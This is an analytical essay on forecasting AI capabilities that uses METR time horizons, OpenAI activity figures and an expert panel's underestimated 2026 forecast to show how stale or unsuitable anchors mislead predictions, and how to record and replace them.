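Measures of activity can be even worse anchors than benchmarks. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers ran 11 times as much agent working time in October as in May, a doubling about every six weeks. Over roughly the past year, OpenAI's internal capability index rose at 16.4 points a year, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, though the two combine different benchmarks. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September, warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its activity figures.

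Someone forecasting fully automated research needs evidence even closer to that target. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That change may be important, but an anecdote about two models doesn't provide a growth rate.

The general test is to compare growth in the score with growth in the target over the same period. METR's rate implies 1.75 doublings in seven months. OpenAI's implied horizons grew by 1.4 doublings at 50% and 0.37 at 80%, so a forecast of reliable work at OpenAI should use only about a fifth of METR's rate. Starting from 16 minutes, the 80% horizon would reach about 26 minutes by October 2027 at that slower rate and 2.2 hours at METR's (own arithmetic). OpenAI's next reports should soon show which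 rate is closer.

### Forecasts that results overtook

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, asked a panel to predict METR's 80% horizon at the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was already 3.1 hours. Nearly 90% of the growth the panel expected, measured in doublings, had happened with almost eight months left. If the horizon doubles every four months, the rest would take about 16 days (own arithmetic). Results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, also exceeded the panel's forecast.

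The forecast of time horizons could have missed because of a stale baseline, too little adjustment or bad luck. The table separates the first two, assuming the 1.5-hour baseline was current in late April (own arithmetic).

| Starting point | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, late April | 3.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 3.1 hours, 8 May | 7.2 hours | 12 hours |

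The panel's median almost exactly matches the forecast obtained by applying METR's slowest doubling time to the old baseline. Updating the baseline doubles the forecast, and using the faster rate multiplies it by about 1.7.

Bad luck can explain why the baseline became outdated so quickly, but the best explanation for the low median is that it assumed growth that was too slow. Mythos Preview raised the record by about one doubling, a normal step for a new record model, while the median allowed for only 1.2 doublings by December, little more than one such step. The new model made the error obvious sooner. It isn't clear that this was anchoring bias in the psychological sense. Panel members may have deliberately trusted METR's full history since 2019, which was a defensible choice even though it turned out badly.

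People close to the data make similar mistakes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, concludes that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. By February, agents had completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so reaching 24 hours required just one doubling in ten months.

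A different error appears in forecasts of models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete, when they don't write out their reasoning. An earlier study, Think Fast, used data up to April 2026 and predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds a value for GPT-6 Astra in line with a separate 30-minute estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, based on mathematics alone.

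The data were only about five months old when Astra came out, so their age can't explain much of this. The forecast implied that the horizon would double roughly once a year, so five months accounts for less than half a doubling (own arithmetic). A jump in ability is a more likely explanation, because Astra did much better on tasks that require several sequential reasoning steps. The new figure is also an unreliable anchor, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks behind it.

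### Replacing the anchor

When one of these signs appears, the forecaster should look for a replacement that measures the same target under current conditions. If some models have been scored on both tests, those scores can link the old series to the new one, as with METR's two task suites. If no link is possible, the forecaster has to start the new series without the old data and allow a wide range for its drift.

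Sometimes no better anchor is available. From May to November 2026, no METR task suite could reliably measure the strongest models' 50% horizons. A forecaster could keep the last reliable value and widen the range, or switch to the 80% horizon.

A stale anchor is much easier to notice if its date, version and conditions are on record. Costa's database also stores corrections, contamination findings and new versions as separate dated events, so a user can see which results came before a change. For a single forecast, a short note is enough, such as this one for Opus 4.5.

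| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 320 minutes, 95% interval 170 to 729 |
| Measure | METR 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Model's release | 24 November 2025 |
| Publication | 29 January 2026 |
| Doubling time used | 131 days |
| Review date | 19 February 2026 |
| Review earlier if | METR changes its tasks or analysis, or publishes a new record |

The review date is 87 days after the model's release, when the gap between the fast and slow rates becomes as large as the measurement error. Setting the date in advance prevents the forecaster from keeping an anchor because its forecast is convenient, or dropping it after one unwelcome result. The date would have worked well here, because METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February.

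The old forecast should stay on record after the change, and its original terms should decide whether it was right.
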